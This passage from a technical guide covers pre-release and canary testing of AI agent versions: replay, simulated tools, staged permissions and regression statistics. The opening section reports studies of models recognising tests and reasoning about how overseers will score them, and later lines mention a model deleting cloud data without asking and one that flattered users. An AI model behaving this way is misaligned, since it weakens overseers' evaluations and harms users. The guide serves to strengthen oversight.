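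### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Models often recognise purpose-written tests and may behave better in them than they would with a real user. Replay largely avoids this problem. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or acts against their wishes.

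Williams and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each record came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how its overseers will check or score it, and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

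| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The gap between replay and ordinary tests is so large that measurement details hardly affect it. The second copy seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Real conversations seldom contain these signs, and many of the 5% it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

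The experiment doesn't show whether a candidate would notice that earlier replies attributed to it don't sound like its own, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. In a real forecast, the candidate reads earlier replies by a different model. The classifier also had to choose between real use and a test, not between real and replayed traffic. The second task is harder but closer to what an evasive model would need to do.

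Replay also can't help when the task itself gives the test away. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, separates test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from test awareness caused by the task. Many dangerous tasks probably don't yet come up in models' real work, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the environment is. Past traffic contains few such tasks to replay. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a partial answer called LURE, which replays a real agent's work and adds a test request at the end, so the setting is real but the request is still artificial.

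### Replaying the work of agents

The results so far concern single chat replies, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task. As in a shadow test, the candidate must not act on the real systems. In a replay, the files, databases and websites it would read have also changed since the recording.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded Codex tasks by OpenAI's own employees, all with a complete copy of the code as it stood at the time. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

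- The original record. If the candidate made the same call as the old model, it could get the same result, including any temporary failure. The researchers consider such failures important because unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehaviour.
- The code from the time of the task, in an isolated container. The simulator could run commands there and return the true output, as long as they needed no network or other outside system.
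- A searchable database of past tool calls and their results, which showed what a typical response looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the gains added up.

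This is a strong result for coding, but it shows only that the simulated results looked right to one model. A false confirmation that a server has restarted can look exactly like a true one. The researchers had also improved the instructions to the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the simulator had been tuned against this particular judge. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as both the candidate and the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time.

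Rates of misbehaviour are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. The prediction was based partly on tasks that an earlier build of GPT-5.6 Sol had been doing, not only on the old model's traffic.

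The simulation could not rebuild everything outside the code. Its best source was the original record, which becomes less useful once the candidate acts differently from the recorded run. Live shadowing has the same problem of diverging trajectories. Coding tasks suit this method because so much of their environment can be reproduced in a container. For the refund agent, the shop could restore a copy of its order database from the day of the complaint, but it would still have to simulate the customer.

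### Whether outsiders can use the method

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations. To find out whether they could run the test on public data instead, the OpenAI team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

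Forecasts from public WildChat data were less accurate than those from recent private data, with an average error of 2.44× against 1.75×, but they were still informative. They were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough ranking but too weak to support a decision about one behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the WildChat data did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate.

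Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Graders use that reasoning to judge, for instance, whether a model knew that a statement was false. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the conduct categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference may be due to chance.

The public data falls short for agents. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they give across all conduct categories, unless they calculated the two averages differently, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

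Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two sets of results ranked these 11 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Replies to ordinary chats may indicate how prone a model is to serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults.

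An outside auditor still needs access to the candidate before release, which only its developer can give. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is better placed, because it can replay its own recorded traffic as soon as the provider offers the new model. That traffic should represent its customers far better than any public collection.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

Deployment Simulation, like next-step scoring in a shadow test, has the candidate write one reply in a conversation that the old model shaped, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That was a preliminary result about rates of misbehaviour in chat, and it probably doesn't carry over to an agent whose question about a photograph determines whether the shop pays.

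Past traffic also reflects what people believed the old version could do. If the new refund agent can handle exchanges, no recording contains a customer asking for one, because the old agent would have refused or nobody thought to try. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method works when a model's abilities jump suddenly. Recordings are therefore least reliable for large updates, which operators have the most reason to worry about.

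The check after release uses the same grader as the forecast, so a grader that misses half of all false claims will miss them both times, and the forecast will look accurate. People should read a sample of the replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

Recorded tasks may also be shorter than the ones the candidate will take on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. It recommends tests as long as the real tasks, which replay can't easily provide. If the old agent gave up after 20 minutes, the recording ends there, and a candidate that would have kept trying for six hours has to do most of its work in a simulation. Even when a recording captures a failure, one clean replay doesn't prove that the new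 version has fixed it. When OpenAI replayed the settings in which its model had misbehaved, the model might not do the same thing again, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.

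## Canary release: giving the new version a small share of real work

Unlike a shadow test or a replay, a canary release can show how customers respond to a candidate, but the candidate's mistakes then affect real people. For the refund agent, it works like this:

1. The shop freezes the candidate by saving its model name, prompt, tools and settings together under an identifier that nobody can edit afterwards. If someone fixes the prompt halfway through, the fixed agent is a new candidate and the canary starts again.
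2. The shop chooses which customers get the candidate and which similar customers form the comparison group.
3. A router, the software that receives each message before any agent does, sends the chosen customers' complaints to the candidate and logs the version with every task.
4. The shop holds the share steady for an observation period fixed in advance.
5. It then widens the share, stops giving the candidate new complaints while it investigates, or withdraws the candidate and returns its work to the current version.

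Only candidates that have passed offline tests should enter a canary release. *From traces to experiments*, a guide by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva from the monitoring company Datadog, points out that a team that skips those tests learns from its customers about problems that test cases could have caught. The guide also recommends setting the measure of success, the limits on cost and errors, and the decision rule before the canary starts. Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

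### Which unit of work to assign

The simplest router picks a version at random for every message. If the candidate gets 5% of messages and a typical complaint takes six messages, about 26% of complaints involve the candidate at least once (1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26), although the shop meant to expose only 5% of its customers. The shop also almost never sees the candidate handle a complaint from start to finish.

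Customers get inconsistent treatment too. Say the candidate refunds the broken mug at once and writes that no photograph is needed. The customer asks when the money will arrive, and that message goes to the current version, which asks for a photograph. If the customer then leaves a bad rating, and ratings are credited to the last version that replied, it will count against the current version even though the switch caused the problem. arc42, a project that publishes reference material on software architecture, lists switches like this among the standard ways a canary release fails.

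In *Revisions and traffic splitting on Agent Runtime*, a small demonstration on Google's developer forum, Dani split traffic evenly between two very different versions of a research agent. The first answers from a web search in about ten seconds. The second starts a report that takes 10 to 15 minutes and gives the user a reference for collecting it. When Dani sent the same question 12 times, seven requests got the quick answer and five started a report. A user who came back for a finished report could reach the first version, which Dani built only to search the web.

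The shop can avoid such switches by assigning larger units.

| Unit | What stays with one version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One message | Conversations switch between versions |
| Session | One conversation | A customer who returns tomorrow may get the other version |
| Whole task | One complaint, from first message to settlement | The router needs a case number that links the sessions |
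| User | All of one customer's complaints and any saved notes | One person on two devices can look like two users |
| Customer organisation | Everyone at one company | There are few units, of very unequal size |

The unit should include all messages that rely on the same carried-over context. For the refund agent, this means the whole complaint, since a customer may send the photograph a day later in a new session. If the agent keeps notes about customers, the unit should be the customer.

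Larger units also let the shop measure slower effects. According to LaunchDarkly, which sells software for running experiments, a test can attribute an effect to a version only if the effect occurs within the assigned unit. A shop that assigns by complaint can't find out whether easy refunds lead customers to file more claims later, because a customer's next claim may go to the other version.

Assigning versions by user depends on recognising the user. According to LaunchDarkly's *Maintaining consistency across user sessions when running experiments*, the company's software usually can't tell that a phone session and a laptop session belong to one person. LaunchDarkly suggests including only logged-in customers, which leaves fewer people in the test. Assigning by organisation suits business customers. In LaunchDarkly's example, two colleagues could otherwise get different versions. But if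 one company sends 40% of all complaints, the result depends heavily on which version that company gets.

Routers commonly use a fixed calculation instead of a fresh random draw to keep each user with one version. Datadog's *Traffic Splitting and Randomization* describes software that combines the user's identifier with the name of the feature flag and always places the same user in the same bucket. With 100 buckets, the candidate might get buckets 0 to 4. If the shop later widens the share from 5% to 25%, the original customers keep the candidate and those in buckets 5 to 24 join them. But a customer in bucket 12 with an open complaint would then switch versions partway through it, so the router should choose the version when a complaint opens and keep it until the complaint closes.

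### Why the comparison group must work at the same time

Google warns against comparing a candidate's results with the current version's results from an earlier period, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in what operators measure. In its example, a team releases on a Monday and ends up comparing a business day with a weekend. A shop also gets different complaints after Christmas than in November, whichever version answers them.

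The two groups should also contain similar customers. Suppose the current version settles 80% of web complaints and 50% of phone complaints without a human, and each channel brings half the complaints, so it settles 65% overall. The shop releases the candidate on the web only, where it settles 75%. The candidate is 5 percentage points worse than the current version on web complaints, but it looks 10 points better if the shop compares it with the current version's overall rate.

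Group size matters mainly because it affects working conditions. If the candidate handles 5% of complaints on newly started servers, while the current version handles 95% on servers that have been busy for weeks, some of the difference in speed comes from the servers. It is fairer to start a fresh copy of the current version, give it another 5%, and leave the remaining 90% out of the comparison. arc42 recommends comparing rates or groups of equal size, never raw totals. But a larger comparison group gives a more precise estimate of the current version's failure rate, so a shop whose servers make little difference can reasonably use all 95%.

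The two groups can still affect each other. If the candidate keeps retrying a slow payment call, the payment system may slow down for both versions, and comparing them won't reveal the damage. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute limits, such as a maximum response time. arc42 warns about databases that both versions share, because the canary may write data that the stable version can't use. An agent's memory carries the same risk, since the current version may follow a note the candidate saved saying that a customer "never needs to send photographs". The shop should keep the candidate's notes separate until it has made its decision.

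### Share of work and permissions

An operator of an ordinary web service mainly controls how much traffic the candidate gets. An agent's operator can also control what the candidate may do without a person's approval. The maximum possible loss scales with both. If a candidate handles 50 complaints a day and can refund up to 200 dollars on each, it could wrongly pay out at most 10,000 dollars a day. Lowering either the refund limit to 20 dollars or the number of complaints to five a day cuts that maximum to 1,000 dollars.

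Increasing the candidate's share of work exposes it to rarer complaints, while widening its permissions lets it do things it could not do before, so the two changes reveal different faults. A thousand correct small refunds are weak evidence of how it handles a disputed 180-dollar coffee machine. It is better to change one setting at a time, since otherwise the shop can't tell which change caused a new problem.

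Common schedules start with a small share and roughly double it at each step. arc42 gives 1–5% as a typical first step, and Harness' *Traffic shift step*, documentation from a company that sells release software, uses 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% as an example for agents. These figures are conventions, and neither source presents evidence that they work best. The first step should depend on how much harm the shop can tolerate, and later steps on how many cases it needs, which the next section covers. Above 50%, the old version handles the smaller share, and at 100% it no longer handles any work to compare against.

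Here is a possible rollout for a shop that receives 1,000 complaints a day and lets its current version refund up to 200 dollars. The last column assumes one refund per complaint, no mistakes by the people who approve refunds, and the worst possible candidate, which wrongly pays the maximum every time.

| Stage | Candidate's share | Refunds it can pay without approval | Most it could wrongly pay in a day |
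|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None | $0 |
| 2 | 5% | Up to $20 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 25% | Up to $20 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 25% | Up to $200 on a fifth of its complaints, up to $20 on the rest | $14,000 |
| 5 | 25% | Up to $200 | $50,000 |
| 6 | 100% | Up to $200 | $200,000 |

In stage 1 the candidate writes to customers but only proposes refunds, which a member of staff must approve. The shop records a mistake each time staff reject or correct a proposal. Waiting for approval delays the money, so the candidate's customers may be less satisfied regardless of its quality. To keep the comparison fair, the shop can send the comparison group's refunds through the same approval step without telling staff which version proposed them. This means reviewing up to 100 proposals a day, which takes five hours at three minutes each. People who approve good proposals all day tend to stop reading them, so the shop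 should occasionally insert a wrong one to check whether staff notice.

**Small refunds.** In stages 2 and 3, the candidate pays small refunds itself and proposes larger ones for approval. This tests behavior that can't be tested when every refund needs approval, such as what the candidate does when the payment system times out. The payment system has to enforce the size limit because the prompt can't be relied on to do so, just as it can't be relied on to prevent payments in a shadow test. The system also has to limit the total per customer, or the candidate could pay someone $60 as three $20 refunds.

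A limit on refund amounts can't catch underpayment. The faulty tool description from the first section makes the candidate request 40 cents for the 40-dollar mug. A correct request would exceed the limit and go to a person, but a 40-cent refund falls below it and is issued without review. The shop also needs a check that compares each refund with the price of the order.

**The full limit.** Stage 4 raises the limit for only a fifth of the candidate's complaints because going directly from stage 3 to stage 5 would multiply the possible daily loss by ten. An agent with a new limit also counts as a new version, so it needs its own observation period even if earlier stages went well.

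Some events, such as a duplicate payment or an attempt to get around the limit, should stop the rollout at any stage and be investigated the first time they happen, without waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate. Google suggests judging small early stages by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measures as the new version's share of work grows.

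### How long to watch before widening

Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one complete piece of work, such as encoding a video, which takes much longer than a web request. For agents this is only a minimum, because tasks vary in length and some harm appears after the task ends.

The shop can estimate how long the test's results will take by adding three periods. Suppose it gives the candidate new complaints for seven days, to cover a full week. Customers may take up to three days to send a photograph, and most who are unhappy with the outcome complain again within 14 days. The last complaint may then close on day 10, and its effects may not be visible until day 24.

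If the candidate keeps handling 50 complaints a day in the meantime, it will have handled 1,200 by day 24, and a fault that takes two weeks to show would affect many of them. If the shop stops giving it new complaints after the seventh day, only 350 are at risk, but the candidate then sits idle for more than two weeks. That wait is probably worthwhile if the shop has just widened the candidate's permissions, and excessive if it has changed one sentence in an email.

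Comparing versions too early favours fast ones. After one day, the finished complaints are mostly easy ones that needed no photograph. A candidate that rarely asks for photographs finishes more of its complaints by then, including some it should have checked. The fix is to follow every complaint opened in the same period for the same number of days and include those still unfinished in the results.

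Increasing the share during the test can mislead in a similar way. Datadog's *Subject Types* explains that, by default, the company's analysis counts events from a user's first exposure until the experiment ends. If the shop goes from 5% to 25% in the third week, most of the candidate's users will have been in the test for only a few days, while the current version's users will have had three weeks to complain again. The candidate will seem to cause fewer repeat complaints even if it is no better. The shop should analyse each stage separately or give every user the same follow-up time.

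Frequent releases limit how long each stage can last. Six stages of 24 days would take almost five months, and the provider might update the model before they ended. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, sets a goal of deploying improvements in behaviour daily. At that pace, harm that takes two weeks to appear shows up about 14 versions later. One compromise is to wait longest after each increase in permissions and shorten the stages that only add traffic. To detect harm that appears months later, such as customers disputing payments with their card company, the shop can keep a few percent of customers on the old version after the rollout for comparison.

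### What current platforms provide

AWS and Google Cloud both freeze versions automatically. On AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, every update creates a version that nobody can edit. For agents that use its ready-made software, AWS includes the model, system prompt, tools, memory, limits and environment in that version. Google Cloud's *Manage revisions and traffic* describes similar "revisions", which cover the agent's code and many of its settings. Changes to any other setting apply to all revisions. If someone makes such a change during a canary, it affects both the candidate and the comparison group, so comparing them won't reveal it.

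By default, neither platform runs a canary release. Google Cloud sends all traffic to the newest revision unless the operator sets percentages. On AgentCore, according to AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints*, the default endpoint (the address that other programs call) moves to each new version automatically, while endpoints the operator has named stay on their version until someone updates them. An operator who uploads a candidate without changing these defaults may release it to everyone.

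Google Cloud splits traffic by whole percentages, so the smallest possible canary is 1%. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce traffic splitting as a public preview feature for canary deployments. The documentation describes no way to keep a conversation on one revision during a percentage split. The shop's own software could do this by sending each message directly to a chosen revision, which bypasses the split. The documentation also describes no way to compare results or to return traffic automatically when something goes wrong. Both revisions need computing capacity at the same time, and Dani's first attempts at a split failed with a vague error because the agent had room for only one running copy.

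Operators also need to make sure the old revision still exists in case they have to roll back. Google Cloud permanently retires all earlier revisions when an operator changes an agent's connection to Agent Gateway, another of its services. Once an agent reaches its revision limit (100 by default for new agents), Google Cloud also deletes the oldest revisions that receive no traffic.

AWS does more of the comparison itself. Its A/B tests use the session identifier to assign each session to a control or a treatment. For code changes, *Run an A/B test with target-based routing* describes splitting sessions between two endpoints in proportions that the operator sets. For changes to prompts, models or tool descriptions, the operator can instead compare two saved configurations, and AWS scores each session and reports statistical significance. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for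 optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) adds that a person must approve every change the service recommends. Because AWS assigns versions by session, a customer who returns with a photograph the next day could reach the other version unless the shop reuses the session identifier.

Teams can also choose who gets the new version by customer group instead of by percentage. Eclipse LMOS's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, documentation for an open-source platform for running several agents, describes releasing a version to chosen channels or customer groups. In its example, a support agent goes to web customers first while developers adapt it for voice calls. This makes sense when a feature suits one channel, but the web results don't predict the voice results. The documentation gives no percentages or rules for deciding when to widen the release.

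Datadog mostly provides measurement tools. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November that the company was adding online experiments, which compare agent versions on real traffic. Datadog's *Experiments* lists them as a preview that customers must request. The experiments assign users at random and compare cost, the amount of text processed, or quality scores that the operator defines. The agent data comes from completed records, so a test of long tasks could favour the faster version, as described above. Operators can also import assignments from another system, but Datadog then excludes anyone who saw both versions. Frequent users are more likely to have seen both, so the remaining sample may contain too many occasional users.

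AWS's guidance recommends using alarms to automatically trigger a procedure that restores the earlier version when quality crosses a threshold. It suggests initially setting the thresholds at the current version's level and tightening them later. It also recommends triggering a rollback on purpose to check that the procedure works. arc42 proposes a similar drill, in which the operator releases a deliberately bad version, such as one with an added 5% error rate, and checks that the system withdraws it before its share of the work grows. For the refund agent, a suitable bad version would request the wrong amount, since a web server's error count would miss that fault.

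The benefits vendors claim have much less support than the functions they document. AWS's guidance states that staged rollout and automatic rollback cut incident response from hours to minutes, but gives no measurements. Virani and colleagues, who include a product marketer and a product manager, write that teams improve agents faster when monitoring and experiments share a platform, but they give no comparison. Both claims are plausible. AWS's guidance covers increasing a new version's traffic in stages, but not its permissions, so a shop that wants to begin with approved proposals and small refunds would have to build those limits into its own payment system.

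## How to tell whether the new version is worse

In the first week of the refund shop's canary, the candidate mishandled 11 of its 350 complaints, and the current version mishandled 7 of the 350 in the comparison group. The candidate may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance. To tell which, the shop needs to know what counts as mishandling and how large a difference chance alone can produce.

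### What to measure

An agent can reach the right result in a bad way, so the team has to measure its actions as well as its results.

| Measure | What the shop counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Complaints settled with the correct refund or refusal | If the shop counts repeat complaints instead, an agent that pays everyone looks good |
| Forbidden or unneeded tool calls | Attempts to exceed the refund limit or open another customer's order | The payment system blocks the attempt, so the outcome looks normal |
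| Retries | Repeated calls to the same tool on one complaint | A slow day at the payment company raises the count for both versions |
| Cost | Model and tool charges per settled complaint | An agent that passes hard complaints to staff looks cheap unless the shop includes their time |
| Delay | Time from first message to settlement | An average hides a few very long waits |
| Human corrections | Proposed refunds that staff change or reject | Staff who have stopped reading correct nothing |

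Google recommends ranking possible measures by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and using no more than about a dozen. Each measure needs a limit on acceptable change that is strict enough to stop bad candidates but loose enough to let good ones through. If the measures are noisy, operators learn to ignore the canary or switch it off, so Google suggests leaving out errors that users often cause themselves, such as requests for pages that don't exist. The shop could likewise leave out failed lookups where the customer mistyped the order number.

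An average can hide long delays. If the current version answers every message in 30 seconds, while the candidate answers 98% in 27 seconds and 2% in 177 seconds, both average 30 seconds. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the same problem at Netflix, where engineers consider long waits before a video starts a severe regression, even if they are infrequent. The paper's test compares the whole range of waiting times, and the candidate passes only if, for every length of wait, the data are consistent with it serving at least as large a share of requests within that time as the current version does.

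Customer ratings can also be misleading because people may like answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found with a 2025 model update that flattered users.

### Regressions in one type of task

Suppose 95% of complaints are about domestic deliveries and 5% are about deliveries abroad, and the current version handles 90% of each correctly. The candidate handles 92% of the domestic complaints correctly but only 60% of those about deliveries abroad. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60% = 90.4%, so a shop that looks only at the total sees a slight improvement.

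*CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression tests for language-model systems, recommends tracking "slices", which are groups of related cases that the model is expected to handle uniformly well or badly. A single failed case may be due to chance, and the overall average is too coarse.

A large fall in a small group doesn't take many cases to detect. About 30 foreign complaints per version are usually enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60%, and a canary of 600 complaints would include about that many. But checking more groups produces more false alarms. A test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. With 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The shop should choose its groups before the canary, since anyone who searches the results afterwards can find some group that did badly.

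*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for damage confined to one group. The test compares the most striking fall in any group with how striking the largest fall would be in simulations where no group had become worse. The researchers applied it to a lower-precision version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks. The version scored only 0.11 percentage points lower overall, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), but the largest-fall test gave p = 0.014. That suggests the version became worse on one benchmark, although the researchers tested 13 altered models in several ways, so this result could be a false alarm.

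### How much results vary when nothing has changed

The shop needs to know how much the current version's results vary between identical runs before it blames the candidate for a difference. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running coding agents built on three open models, in 12 set-ups, ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and turning the model's randomness setting to zero didn't remove the variation.

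Runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one example, the agent wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, then chose different search commands and fixed the bug only in the second run. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

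Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of the full set of problems per version, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Repeating the same problems reduces the effect of this variation but adds no new kinds of problem. If the test set doesn't resemble customers' requests, even 36 runs can give a precise result that doesn't show which version handles those requests better.

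They also recommend reporting pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. One of their agents solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts. A new version can match the current version's average while becoming less consistent, so that two customers with the same complaint get different answers. Replaying each recorded complaint several times would reveal the inconsistency.

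*Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) argues that any analysis of regressions must separate them from normal variation between runs. The researchers, from IBM and Red Hat, re-ran 40 recorded tasks from each of two benchmarks with the same model and agent software. The median re-run used about as much text as the recording, but at the 95th percentile the input was 4.98 times the recorded amount. One very expensive run is therefore weak evidence that the new version costs more.

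The tools called in each turn of the re-runs overlapped with the recorded ones by only 20–30%. For long tasks like these, a shadow test that compares tool calls will find many differences even between identical versions. The second copy of the current version, suggested earlier to check the test setup, is therefore also needed to measure this variation.

Gretz and colleagues reduce the variation by replaying sessions with recorded tool results and, where possible, forcing the model to choose the recorded tool. Input then stayed within 1.18 times the recorded amount at the 95th percentile. Replaying sessions this way makes it fair to compare speed and capacity, but it removes many of the decisions that a new agent version might get wrong.

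For task quality, they run a fixed suite of quick tasks that the model has passed before and list any that now fail. They describe no statistical test for this comparison, and their way of choosing tasks can create false regressions. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time, a single pass can put the task in the suite, and the unchanged agent will still fail it in 30% of later runs. Rerunning the current version on the suite alongside the candidate corrects for this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares such results to "flaky" tests in ordinary software and reports that no comprehensive framework yet exists for managing variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside systems.

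### The chance of seeing a fault at all

A canary can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs while the canary is running. If a fault affects a share *p* of tasks, independently of one another, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a larger company handles 50,000 tasks a day and gives the candidate 1% of them, the candidate handles 500 a day. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 then has a 39% chance of occurring at least once on the first day (1 − 0.999^500) and a 95% chance within six days (1 − 0.999^3,000).

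As with replay, after *n* tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A first day of 500 tasks without a failure therefore rules out only rates above about 0.6%, and a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 failures a day at full traffic.

Someone also has to notice the fault. If the company's monitoring detects only half the occurrences, the effective rate is *p*/2, and the chance of detecting the fault within six days falls from 95% to 78%.

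### How many tasks a comparison needs

Most failures also occur under the current version, so the shop usually has to compare two rates. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 tasks per group. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

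The larger company would collect 3,800 tasks in eight days. The refund shop, whose candidate gets 50 complaints a day, would need 76 days. In its seven-day stage, the shop can reliably detect only a rise in the failure rate from 2% to about 6%, so 11 failures against 7 don't establish whether the candidate is worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 percentage points better to 3.5 points worse.

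A larger comparison group helps up to a point. If the larger company compares its 1% canary with all the remaining traffic, the candidate needs about 2,300 tasks instead of 3,800. The main uncertainty is then in the candidate's own failure rate, which more data on the current version can't reduce.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) recommends three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The developer decides in advance how much worse the candidate may be, and the verdict is inconclusive if there are too few trials to tell whether it exceeds that margin. If the shop's margin is 1 percentage point, its week of results is inconclusive. If the shop instead passed any candidate whose difference wasn't statistically significant, collecting less data would make a worse candidate more likely to pass.

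**Related tasks.** The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from one session often succeed or fail together. If the company assigns whole sessions to a version and each contains *m* tasks, it has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a session are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different sessions, and 1 if all the tasks in a session succeed or fail together. With six tasks per session and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2, so the 3,800 tasks become 7,600. For large groups, even a small ρ matters. If the company assigns versions by customer organisation, with 400 tasks each and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 9. When agents work together, one task can also affect another in a different group, which a later section covers.

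### Checking results before the test ends

Operators check results as they come in so that they don't have to wait eight days to withdraw a candidate that is obviously failing. But the usual statistical tests are designed for a single check. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues report that Netflix developers had been repeating such tests during canaries to catch regressions early.

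A *sequential test* limits the false-alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks the results. The classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad failure rate, such as 3%, than an acceptable one, such as 2%.

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.
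3. If the score rises above 16, the operator withdraws the candidate. If it falls below 0.21, the candidate passes. Between those limits, the test continues.

The chosen error rates determine the limits. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the upper limit is 0.80/0.05 and the lower limit is 0.20/0.95. A candidate that fails on 20% of tasks reaches the upper limit after about 40 tasks on average. A candidate with a true failure rate of 2% or 3% takes roughly 700 to 900 tasks on average to reach either limit, compared with about 1,400 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

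This simple version compares the candidate with a fixed rate, while a canary usually compares two live groups. Lindon and colleagues' sequential test handles two groups and can also stop when any remaining difference is too small to matter. A test that stops only for regressions could run forever on a good candidate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential canary test for counts of events such as errors or successful sign-ins. This test could also suit counts of retries and blocked tool calls.

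Stopping early also saves money in tests before release. Bhardwaj calculates that 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000–75,000 per check if each agent run cost $5–15. In the experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of trials from 100 to 22. But every trial passed, so every test could stop early. An agent that sometimes fails would often need more trials.

Bhardwaj also condensed each trajectory into a "fingerprint", a short set of numbers describing features such as text length and the pattern of steps. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates never did. Since no pass rate fell, the 86% measures how well the method detects change and doesn't show that the change was harmful. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read some trajectories, but not enough to reject a candidate.

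### Comparing paired results from a shadow test

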